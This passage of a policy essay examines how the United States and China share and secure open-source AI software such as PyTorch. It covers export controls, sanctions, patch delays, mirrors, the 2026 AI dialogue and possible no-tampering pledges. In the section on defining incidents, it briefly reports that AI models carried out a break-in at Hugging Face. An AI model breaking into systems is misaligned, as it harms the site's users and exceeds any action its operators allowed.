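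Recent rules support that judgement. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but it exempted weights that developers had already published. The Commerce Department never enforced that rule and formally withdrew it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). That document also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad, but none of the main changes it announces concerns published software.

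### What Huawei may do

The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019, and added 84 more over the next 15 months. Suppliers need a licence to send them almost anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A week after the first listing, the Linux Foundation (2019) told its projects that meetings, training, membership fees and work on open-source code fell outside the rules.

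If a Huawei engineer proposes a change that makes PyTorch run better on Ascend, Huawei's AI chip, a Meta engineer can review it on GitHub because the code and the review comments are both public. But if the Meta engineer phones the Huawei engineer to explain an unpublished method that Meta uses on its own chips, the Meta engineer is exporting technology and probably needs a licence. A call that only repeated PyTorch's public documentation would not need one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) confirms that spoken information can count as technology. It exempts some exchanges made while developing technical standards, but not one-on-one conversations about other things.

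Early warnings about flaws are harder to classify, since a fix that maintainers send to Huawei two weeks before its release is not yet public. The Linux Foundation argued that such warnings are lawful because the published-software rule also covers material submitted in the hope of publication. But the regulation lists the recipients as co-authors, editors, reviewers, researchers and conference organisers, which does not include a company repairing its own servers. In August 2019 the Commerce Department posted an opinion on how the rule applied to certain releases to Huawei, then withdrew it, so maintainers who warn Huawei depend on their own lawyers' reading of the rule.

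| Activity | Does it need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Huawei downloads PyTorch or submits a public patch | No |
| Huawei attends a foundation's meetings or pays its fees | No |
| Maintainers send Huawei a fix shortly before they publish it | No, in the Linux Foundation's view |
| An American company shares low-level technology with Huawei while drafting a standard meant for publication | No, under the 2022 exemption |
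| An American engineer gives Huawei private advice based on unpublished designs | Yes, in most cases |
| Nvidia sends Huawei an update to its closed CUDA libraries | Probably |

Uncertainty about the rules can keep engineers from working together even where the law allows it. After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, American companies took less part in standards work because they didn't know when they needed a licence. A first exemption, in 2020, covered only Huawei and its affiliates, and most commenters said companies were still unsure. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the exemption to every organisation on the list. Officials had decided that losing American influence over standards was a greater danger than letting listed companies see some low-level technology.

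The 2022 exemption doesn't cover private help with repairing open-source code. An American engineer who gets a technical question from a colleague at Huawei may find it easier to ignore the message than to consult a lawyer.

### The lists in 2026

Two of the Chinese companies in the PyTorch Foundation, Huawei and Cambricon, are on the Entity List. The version in force in July 2026, available in the eCFR, includes subsidiaries of Huawei, along with Cambricon and several of its subsidiaries. The Commerce Department added Cambricon and those subsidiaries in December 2022. Officials review licence applications for these companies under a presumption of denial. Alibaba is not on the list.

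In June 2026, the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, the developer of PaddlePaddle, to a list of companies that allegedly help China's military, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The listing imposes no formal sanctions, as Baptista and Chen (2026) explain in *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. It restricts Pentagon contracts with Alibaba and, from 2027, purchases of Alibaba's products through other companies. Alibaba denies any military ties and is suing to get off the list. The injunction it won in October protects only Pentagon contractors that share lobbyists with it.

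The Pentagon's list can also affect exports. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns companies that deal with listed firms about separate limits on sending controlled items to military users in China. Those limits don't cover published software either. The listing is more likely to discourage the use of Qwen, because a defence contractor may decide that building on an Alibaba model isn't worth the trouble.

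More companies could soon face restrictions. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that by June 2026 a panel of American agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The government has also suspended until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend the list's limits to companies at least half owned by listed ones, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Neither step would bring PyTorch under the EAR, but each would increase the number of Chinese engineers Americans hesitate to talk to privately.

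### How sanctions reached Linux

A project can lose contributors while its code stays public, as happened when Linux removed Russian maintainers in October 2024. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, at first cited only "compliance requirements" and said the maintainers could return if they supplied enough documentation. James Bottomley, another senior developer, later explained that the lawyers were applying US Treasury sanctions, which also cover employers that a sanctioned company owns or controls. Bottomley hoped that removing the maintainers would satisfy the Treasury, so that developers would not also have to remove the code those maintainers had written.

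One of the people removed was Serge Semin, who had worked on drivers for chips from Baikal Electronics, a Russian company under Western sanctions. In March 2023, a maintainer of Linux's networking code had already refused changes connected with Baikal, saying he did not feel comfortable accepting them. Some drivers lost the only person listed as responsible for them, so users had no obvious person to report flaws to.

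Export controls apply to what Americans send abroad, and published code is exempt, so they don't stop PyTorch's developers from accepting a patch written at Huawei. But the Treasury's strictest sanctions forbid most dealings with a person or company, including services in either direction, so reviewing a sanctioned engineer's patch might break the law even if all of it were public.

If the Treasury imposed such sanctions on Huawei, section 734.7 would not help a Huawei engineer remain a maintainer. Huawei could probably keep copying PyTorch from the internet, but its engineers would find it much harder to work with Americans to fix it, and both countries would be running the same code with fewer people maintaining it.

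### Chinese substitutes

Beijing has prepared for losing access to American software, but it doesn't try to replace all of it. chinapolicy describes a strategy in which Chinese developers replace foreign products where they can and build backups where they can't. They also build their own tools around programs too deeply embedded to remove and try to gain influence in popular international projects.

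The backups include two AI frameworks, Huawei's MindSpore and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. Together they are used only about a third as much in China as PyTorch and TensorFlow, and chinapolicy calls them insurance, not yet substitutes. MindSpore runs on top of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA. Huawei said in 2025 that it would make CANN open source. Americans could then read the code, but few have an Ascend chip to run it on.

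Replacement has gone further in operating systems. openEuler, which Huawei backs, accounted for 57.3% of new server installations in China in 2025, up from 50.2% the year before. But openEuler is a version of Linux, so these figures overstate how far the two countries' software has separated. A fix to the Linux kernel still protects openEuler's users once openEuler's developers merge it. Kubernetes, a program from Google for managing large numbers of servers, still has around 70% of the Chinese market, and Chinese companies are among its largest contributors.

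Since users in mainland China lost normal access to Hugging Face in 2023, many have turned to ModelScope or to unofficial mirrors such as hf-mirror, which work with Hugging Face's own download tool after the user changes one setting. Mirrors let these users download files, but a user who discovers that a file is malicious still has to find a way to tell Hugging Face.

Chinese developers haven't abandoned foreign sites. Gitee, the Chinese alternative to GitHub, has about 14 million users, compared with GitHub's 150 million. chinapolicy attributes the gap partly to Beijing, which encourages developers to use global platforms because they are a free resource and a way to gain influence. Chinese regulators can also penalise domestic hosts that fail to verify users' identities or remove problematic models promptly. If these duties become too heavy, they could drive developers away from the platforms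 Beijing wants to strengthen.

### Chinese chips inside PyTorch

Huawei has its own framework, but it is also adapting PyTorch to its chips, and so is Cambricon. Customers with years of PyTorch code are more likely to buy Huawei's Ascend chips if they don't have to rewrite that code. Fred Li of Huawei told the Linux Foundation that Ascend had become the first additional platform in PyTorch. The company now wants "native development, native release, native distribution", so that programmers get the same experience on Ascend as on any other chip.

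PyTorch can support rival chips because it separates the request for a calculation from the code that performs it. When a program multiplies two tables of numbers, a component called the dispatcher checks which chip holds them and looks up the right function for that chip. The programmer can therefore write the same line for an Nvidia chip, where the function calls CUDA's libraries, and for an Ascend chip, where Huawei's function calls CANN.

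Suppose a company in Hangzhou has 100 servers, of which 60 run PyTorch on Nvidia chips and 40 run MindSpore on Ascend. Once PyTorch works well on Ascend, the company moves every server to PyTorch and replaces 40 of its Nvidia servers with Ascend ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that a PyTorch fix protects | 60 | 100 |
| Servers that a CUDA fix protects | 60 | 20 |
| Servers that a CANN fix protects | 40 | 80 |

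The company now has more of its framework in common with the engineer in San Francisco, and less of its chip software. The flaw Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba found was in how PyTorch loads model files, above the dispatcher, so one fix worked for every kind of chip. But fixing a flaw in CUDA does not help users of CANN, or the reverse.

The two governments' shared interest in repairing PyTorch would therefore grow. But a Chinese agency would have less reason to disclose a flaw in CUDA, and an American agency has hardly any reason to disclose one in CANN.

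American law complicates the joint work on PyTorch. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain of Huawei's Ascend chips may itself violate export controls. An American maintainer therefore can't buy one to test a security fix without risking a violation. Huawei has to run those tests and report the results, and the maintainer has to decide whether to trust them.

### How a fix reaches a copy

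Two countries that use the same code may use different versions of it. A mirror that updates every few hours passes on a fix the same day. Someone who keeps an altered copy has to merge the fix by hand, check that it doesn't conflict with the alterations, test the result and persuade customers to install it. If the copy is based on an old version, the faulty lines may look different or be in another file.

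Suppose PyTorch's developers publish a fix, and attackers need ten days to work out from it how to exploit the flaw. The engineer in San Francisco installs the new version on day three and is never exposed to that attack. A supplier in Hangzhou maintains an altered copy. Its staff take two days to notice the fix, eight to adapt it and 15 to test it. Its customers need another five to install it, so they are exposed from day ten to day 30. If AI tools cut the attackers' work to one day, the customers in Hangzhou are exposed for 29 days instead of 20, and the engineer in San Francisco is exposed for two.

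Real delays can be much longer. In *An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (2021), Zhang and colleagues tracked security fixes from Linux to the altered copies that phone makers install. Nearly half of the fixes took about 200 days or more to arrive, and between 10% and 30% took over a year. Phones probably get fixes unusually slowly, because several companies alter and test the code in turn. A cloud company that controls its own servers can install fixes faster.

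Nobody seems to have made a similar measurement for Chinese copies of AI software, but there is at least one example. PyTorch 2.6.0, which repaired Zhou's flaw, came out in January 2025. That summer, releases of the vLLM plug-in for Ascend chips still called for PyTorch 2.5.1. Users who followed the instructions had a version with a publicly known critical flaw about half a year after the repair, though they were in danger only if they opened a malicious pickle file.

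Delay can also be useful. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23. A mirror that updated at 11:00 and again at 14:00 would have missed it. One that updated at noon and midnight would have kept offering it for more than ten hours after PyPI had stopped. Mirror operators could avoid this problem by copying removals immediately and new releases more slowly, except for urgent fixes.

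Fixes can also remain in a private copy. If an engineer at Alibaba Cloud fixes a flaw in the company's own version of PyTorch but doesn't send the fix to the main project, Alibaba's customers are protected while everyone else remains exposed. An attacker who compares the two versions may also learn where the flaw is. Alibaba has a reason to share its fixes, because otherwise it has to reapply them whenever it updates from the main project, but that reason weakens as the two versions diverge.

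Huawei's plan for native support would reduce this drift. If PyTorch's developers tested and released the Ascend version together with the others, Ascend users could install a security fix the day it came out, without waiting for Huawei to adapt a separate plug-in.

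## Which further steps the two countries could take together

Huawei's engineers could get fixes to Ascend users sooner without help from either government. But only governments can change China's two-day reporting rule, settle which private conversations American export controls allow, or promise that their spies will leave PyTorch alone. American and Chinese officials began talking about AI again in 2026, though apparently not about shared software.

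### What the governments have discussed

Officials from the two countries had met about AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Talks resumed after President Trump visited President Xi in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two sides would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue, according to Brookings (2026). Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

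Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. He proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but didn't explain how this would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Only twelve days before the meeting, three American agencies had accused six Chinese firms, including Alibaba, of stealing the output of American models to train their own. China called the accusation groundless.

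Xi then travelled to Washington. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. A few hours later, the White House announced one, in which the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI.

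The White House promised another exchange "by November", and Beijing promised one in November, but no date had been set by 17 November (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). There seems to be no public report of a separate November round between officials. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

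Neither government appears to have named open-source software as a topic. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover testing of advanced models before release and human control over the technology, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the incident channel, which comes closest to covering open-source software. But EconoTimes pointed out that the governments haven't said who would staff the channel or how serious an incident would have to be before it is used.

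The break-in at Hugging Face in July would probably qualify as an incident, since OpenAI's models carried it out and people in many countries use the site. The October attack on LiteLLM, its second of the year after one in March, might not. Someone used stolen login tokens to tamper with a package that AI developers use, but no model is known to have misbehaved. If officials want to hear about such attacks, they will have to define "incident" to include them.

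A channel also works only if the other side answers. Lim and Kok recall that in 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

### Norms that both countries have accepted

In 2015 a United Nations group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The General Assembly called on all members to follow them. A later group of 25 experts, again including an American and a Chinese member, reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and added advice on applying them.

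Under one norm, states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the integrity of the supply chain so that people can trust digital products, and should try to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions", including backdoors. Under another, states should encourage people to report vulnerabilities responsibly and should share information about remedies. In 2021 the experts suggested that states could prohibit hidden functions, agree on common rules for supply chain security and give legal protection to researchers who look for vulnerabilities.

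The experts didn't define the hardest terms, including which steps are reasonable and when a hidden function is harmful. A location check in an Nvidia chip might not count as hidden if a public American law required it, but Beijing could still call it harmful. They also set no deadline for disclosing a vulnerability and didn't say whether a government may exploit it before then. American officials who keep a flaw secret and review the decision each year can claim to respect the norm, and so can Chinese officials who collect reports of flaws within two days.

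No inspector checks whether states comply with the norms, and a state that breaks one faces no set penalty. Much of the 2021 advice also assumes that a company makes the product. A government can order a company to improve its security, but such an order would have done little to help Lasse Collin, who maintained XZ Utils unpaid and almost alone, and who needed another maintainer.

### Four risks of working with a rival

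Each government would want to know what it might lose before agreeing to anything more specific. Bucknall and colleagues describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety.

Joint work may make AI more powerful for everyone. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for example, makes it safer but also more useful. Joint work may also help a country's rival more than the country itself, which matters most to the country that is ahead. It may expose secrets, since some research requires them. Researchers estimating how AI could attack a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak. And it may let the rival do harm, for example by putting a backdoor into a system the two countries build together.

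Bucknall and colleagues expect rivals to agree more easily on protocols, meaning written procedures and standards, than on building shared infrastructure. Writing a protocol mostly means recording what everyone already knows. Neither side needs access to the other's systems, so each has little opportunity to steal and none to sabotage. Infrastructure such as computers and software tools has many uses, including harmful ones, and a partner can tamper with it. The researchers don't conclude that rivals should avoid building infrastructure together.

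PyTorch is closer to infrastructure than to a protocol, but Americans and Chinese already share it. A new agreement to protect it would therefore give China little that it doesn't have. Refusing an agreement wouldn't remove the risk of a contributor planting a backdoor, because contributors from both countries can already propose changes.

Protocols can also be more dangerous than the comparison suggests. In 2006 the American standards institute NIST approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption programs need. The next year, two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen the method's constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the standard, and NIST withdrew it. Juniper, an American maker of network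 equipment, had used the method in its firewalls. In 2012 unknown attackers replaced one of the constants, which allowed them to decrypt customers' traffic.

Politics can also distort standards without any sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies often promote standards that favour their own industries, citing Chinese conduct at the International Telecommunication Union as an example. They consider such misuse by China an exception and think the most influential standards bodies still work well.

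### Five possible steps

The table uses the four risks to assess five steps the two countries could take. Bucknall and colleagues didn't assess these steps. Some have been proposed in general terms, but their application to American and Chinese AI software is illustrative.

| Step | Makes AI more powerful | Helps the rival more | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm | Origin of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
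| Common standards for signing and provenance records | Hardly at all | Hardly at all | Low, if the methods are public | Moderate: a weak standard endangers everyone | UN experts proposed common supply chain rules in 2021; the AI version is an illustration |
| Shared alerts about malicious packages | No | Little | Low to moderate: an alert may show how the sender detects attacks | Moderate: a false alert could block a genuine package | The American notification proposal covers AI incidents; package alerts are an illustration |
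| Joint funding of public audits | Hardly at all | Little | Low for open code, high for CUDA | High, if anyone sees the findings before the maintainers | Illustration |
| Equal early warning of flaws | Hardly at all | Little, if both receive it together | High: the flaws are still secret | High: a government could use a flaw before the fix | Illustration, based on lists such as Xen's |
| A pledge not to tamper with named projects | No | Depends on which country gives up more | Low, unless inspectors want access to spy agencies | Moderate: users may relax their checks | An international commission and Microsoft proposed broader versions; naming AI projects is an illustration |

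None of these steps would make AI much more powerful, which was RAND's analysts' main worry about giving China technical help. The dangers are mostly that the steps could expose secrets or create opportunities for harm, and they are greatest for early warnings.

### Standards that neither country controls

Common standards would help because the present ones depend heavily on American organisations. PyPI accepts proof of a package's origin only from certain build services, none of them Chinese. Its operators could publish the security conditions a service must meet and let a Chinese service such as Gitee apply. The conditions would have to be strict, because a build service that issued false proofs could deceive users everywhere. Engineers would also have to account for China's encryption rules, which require many government and infrastructure systems to use Chinese methods, such as SM3 for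 hashes. Some packages might therefore need two hashes and two signatures.

Sigstore, the free signing service, keeps a public log that people can search for certificates the service should not have issued. But a dishonest operator could show one log to the engineer in San Francisco and another to the engineer in Hangzhou, with a false certificate only in the second, and each log would look complete.

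Independent witnesses can prevent the operator of a public log from showing different versions of it to different users. A witness keeps a short fingerprint of the log, calculated from everything in it. When the log grows, the witness checks that the new version contains all the old entries in the same order, and then signs the new fingerprint. Suppose Tsinghua University ran one witness and Stanford University another, and users accepted a log only if both had signed the same fingerprint. The operator could then show users different logs only by deceiving or corrupting both universities. The universities would not need to trust each other, and they would learn nothing secret because the log is public.

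### Alerts in minutes

A warning about a malicious package is safer to share than news of an unrepaired vulnerability. The attacker already knows about the package and learns from the warning only that somebody has noticed it. But someone who reads about the vulnerability may learn a new way to break into computers.

Speed matters most in responding to a malicious release. Users downloaded the malicious LiteLLM release about 49,000 times in the 103 minutes it was on PyPI. A researcher reported it after 26 minutes. If an automatic alert had stopped further downloads ten minutes after that report, there would have been about 17,000, assuming a steady download rate. Mirrors in China could have used the same alert to delete their copies.

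A telephone line between the US Treasury and a Chinese ministry would hardly be fast enough for warnings about malicious packages. Officials would have to decide whether an incident was serious enough to report, translate the message and find someone to act on it. The organisations that run package registries and mirrors are better placed to exchange alerts. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, already maintains a public, machine-readable list of malicious packages, which Chinese mirror operators can use without an agreement.

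Automatic blocking could let someone who sends false alerts stop thousands of companies from installing PyTorch, perhaps just as its developers released an urgent fix. Mirrors could block a little-known package after one alert but require confirmation from two organisations before blocking a popular one. However, waiting for confirmation would leave tampered versions of popular packages available for longer, and those versions spread fastest.

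### Who sees a flaw first

An audit finds flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so the people who pay for it shouldn't automatically see the results first. Several organisations can share the work, as Hugging Face and its partners did with the audit of Safetensors.

American and Chinese funders could pay for a security audit of PyTorch or vLLM by giving money to the PyTorch Foundation, which could hire a company in a third country. The auditors would report only to the maintainers at first, then publish all their findings once the flaws were fixed. A Chinese company that made PyTorch products and helped to check the findings might have to tell China's industry ministry about them within two days. American funders would face suspicion too, since American agencies may keep secret the flaws they learn about.

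Joint funding could pay for security searches that no company would do alone. In the earlier example of two companies looking for flaws in PyTorch, a small Chinese contribution would have made a longer search worthwhile for both. Governments can also pay by themselves. Germany has funded open-source maintenance since 2022 through what is now its Sovereign Tech Agency, and the resulting fixes reach American and Chinese users without Germany having to negotiate with either government.

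A harder step would be equal early warning, in which maintainers tell qualified companies in both countries about an unpublished flaw at the same time and on the same conditions. Xen's public rules for joining its early-warning list already come close to this, since eligibility depends on what an organisation does rather than where it is. Maintainers could increase confidence in such lists by publishing how many applicants from each country they accept and reject.

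Giving Chinese and American companies the same warning carries unequal risks, because the two-day rule may require a Chinese company to report it to the ministry, while an American company can choose whether to tell its government.

Maintainers could reduce this danger by shortening the notice. If they warned everyone 36 hours before releasing a fix, a Chinese company could wait to report the flaw until 12 hours after the release and still meet the two-day deadline. But it could also report the flaw in the first hour, and officials might expect it to. Thirty-six hours may also be too short for a large cloud company to test a fix and install it on all its servers.

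### What a promise not to tamper would cover

Several groups have proposed that governments stop tampering with software that everyone uses. In 2014 Microsoft suggested that states should not pressure technology companies to insert backdoors. In 2018 the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of experts and former officials that included Americans and Chinese, proposed that no one, including states, should tamper with products during development or production if doing so could seriously destabilise cyberspace. In 2020 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a data security initiative under which suppliers would promise not to install backdoors in their products.

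These proposals bind different parties. Wang's rule on backdoors applied to suppliers, so an intelligence officer who tampered with another country's product might not break it. The Global Commission's proposal applied to governments but allowed them to alter a few individual devices for spying or police work.

A narrower pledge could name the projects it protects, such as PyTorch, vLLM, Safetensors and PyPI. Each government would promise not to secretly alter these projects' code or releases, and not to order or pay anyone else to do so. A short public list would be easier to understand than a general rule about stability. But it might suggest that software left off the list was an acceptable target, and attackers could still reach PyTorch through a dependency nobody had thought to list.

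| Conduct by a government | Would it break the pledge? | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a backdoor into an official PyTorch release | Yes | Anyone who compares the release with its source |
| Orders a company's engineer to submit a deliberate flaw | Yes | Reviewers, if the flaw doesn't look like an ordinary mistake |
| Changes a package only on a mirror that one laboratory uses | Yes, if the pledge covers copies | The laboratory, by comparing hashes with PyPI |
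| Reads maintainers' private reports of flaws | No, because it is spying and changes nothing | The maintainers, perhaps |
| Exploits an accidental flaw without reporting it | No | The victim, perhaps |
| Cuts the other country off from new releases | No | Everyone affected |

The pledge would address the American fear of tampering better than the Chinese fear of losing access. China might therefore also ask the United States to promise not to cut Chinese users off from security fixes to the named projects. The United States could agree without giving up much, because mirrors would pass on most fixes anyway.

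Neither promise would stop governments from exploiting accidental flaws, which may be a larger part of what their hackers do. A pledge that covered those flaws would protect more people, but intelligence agencies would resist it strongly, and nobody could tell whether they were keeping it.

### Finding out who broke it

Somebody first has to find the alteration, which took five weeks and some luck in the case of XZ Utils. Other cases have taken far longer. The American and West German intelligence services secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970 and sold rigged machines to foreign governments for decades. Their ownership became widely known only in 2020. Open-source code is easier to inspect than those machines were, but a deliberate flaw can still look like a programmer's mistake.

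Proving who was responsible is usually harder. Investigators compare the attacker's tools, servers and working hours with those from earlier attacks, but an attacker can imitate all of these. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left clues in their code that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian military officers. Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan.

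Even an agency that knows who was behind an attack may not want to reveal how it knows. Suppose American spies learn of a Chinese operation against PyTorch by reading a Chinese officer's email. If they publish the email, the officer will stop using that account. If they don't, Beijing can call the accusation unfounded, and many people outside the United States will be unable to judge whether it is. The UN experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations, but they did not agree on how much proof would be enough.

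Governments can take months to publicly blame someone for an attack, even when the damage is obvious. In the NotPetya attack of June 2017, attackers tampered with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the malicious code spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia's military eight months later, but Russia denied responsibility.

### Whether an unverified promise would help

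A promise that nobody can reliably check may still make tampering less attractive, because a government loses more if it is caught breaking its word. Suppose a government would gain 3 from putting a backdoor into PyTorch and lose 20 if this became known. If there is a 50% chance that somebody finds the backdoor, and then a 20% chance that the right government is identified, the overall chance of exposure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. The expected loss is therefore 2, which is less than the gain, so the government goes ahead.

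If a public promise doubles the loss from exposure to 40, the expected loss rises to 4 and the government holds back. In this example, the promise changes the government's decision only when the chance of exposure is between 7.5% and 15%. Below that range the government tampers despite the promise, and above it the government would have held back without one.

Better checks also deter tampering. If reproducible builds raised the chance of finding the backdoor to 90%, the overall chance of exposure would be 18%, enough to deter the government even without a promise. But if users checked less because they trusted the promise, and the chance of finding a backdoor fell to 30%, the chance of exposure would drop to 6% and the government would tamper despite its promise. A pledge is therefore useful alongside technical checks but could do harm if it replaced them.

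The two countries have relied on an unverified promise before. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The next year the American security company FireEye reported far fewer successful break-ins by Chinese groups. But the decline had begun in 2014. Xi was reorganising the Chinese military at the time, and American prosecutors had charged five Chinese officers with hacking. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The agreement may have reduced hacking for a while, but nobody can say by how much.

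A no-tampering pledge would be harder to monitor than the 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets. Companies noticed many of the break-ins that FireEye counted, but a government could use a single well-hidden backdoor for years without being caught. Unlike stealing trade secrets, however, tampering with PyTorch could hurt companies in the government's own country, which gives each side some reason to keep the pledge.

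### The case for keeping officials out

Ji'an Zhou of Alibaba could report a flaw to PyTorch's developers because both sides treated it as a technical matter. Under an official agreement, however, a Chinese engineer who reports a flaw might appear to represent Beijing, and an American maintainer who rejects a badly written Chinese patch might seem to be breaking the agreement. Senator Cotton and others who distrust Chinese contributors would also be able to attack the agreement itself.

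Governments sometimes suspend cooperation to punish each other for unrelated acts. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military meetings with the United States and suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs. Chinese companies kept contributing to open-source projects, and Huawei joined the PyTorch Foundation the following year. If the exchange of security fixes had been part of an official agreement, China might have suspended that too.

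Official talks can also leave out the people who build and maintain the software. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked a role for private companies. Diplomats wouldn't know which of PyTorch's dependencies most needed another maintainer.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the two countries would have to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities to set up an alert system, but wouldn't have to trust each other first. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the American research institute Brookings, suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. Public alerts about malicious packages would qualify. Maintainers and former officials could work out the details in a Track II dialogue, where participants don't speak for their governments and can drop an idea without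 embarrassing anyone.

Engineers can run witnesses, share package alerts and arrange audits without officials, so the argument for keeping officials out is strongest for that work. It is weaker where a government's own rules cause the difficulty. The Commerce Department could replace the opinion it withdrew in 2019 with one saying that maintainers may send Huawei a fix without a licence if they will publish the fix within a few days. China's industry ministry could let companies on confidential warning lists wait until a fix is out before reporting the flaw. Each government could act alone, but its change would be easier to defend at home if the other government made one too.
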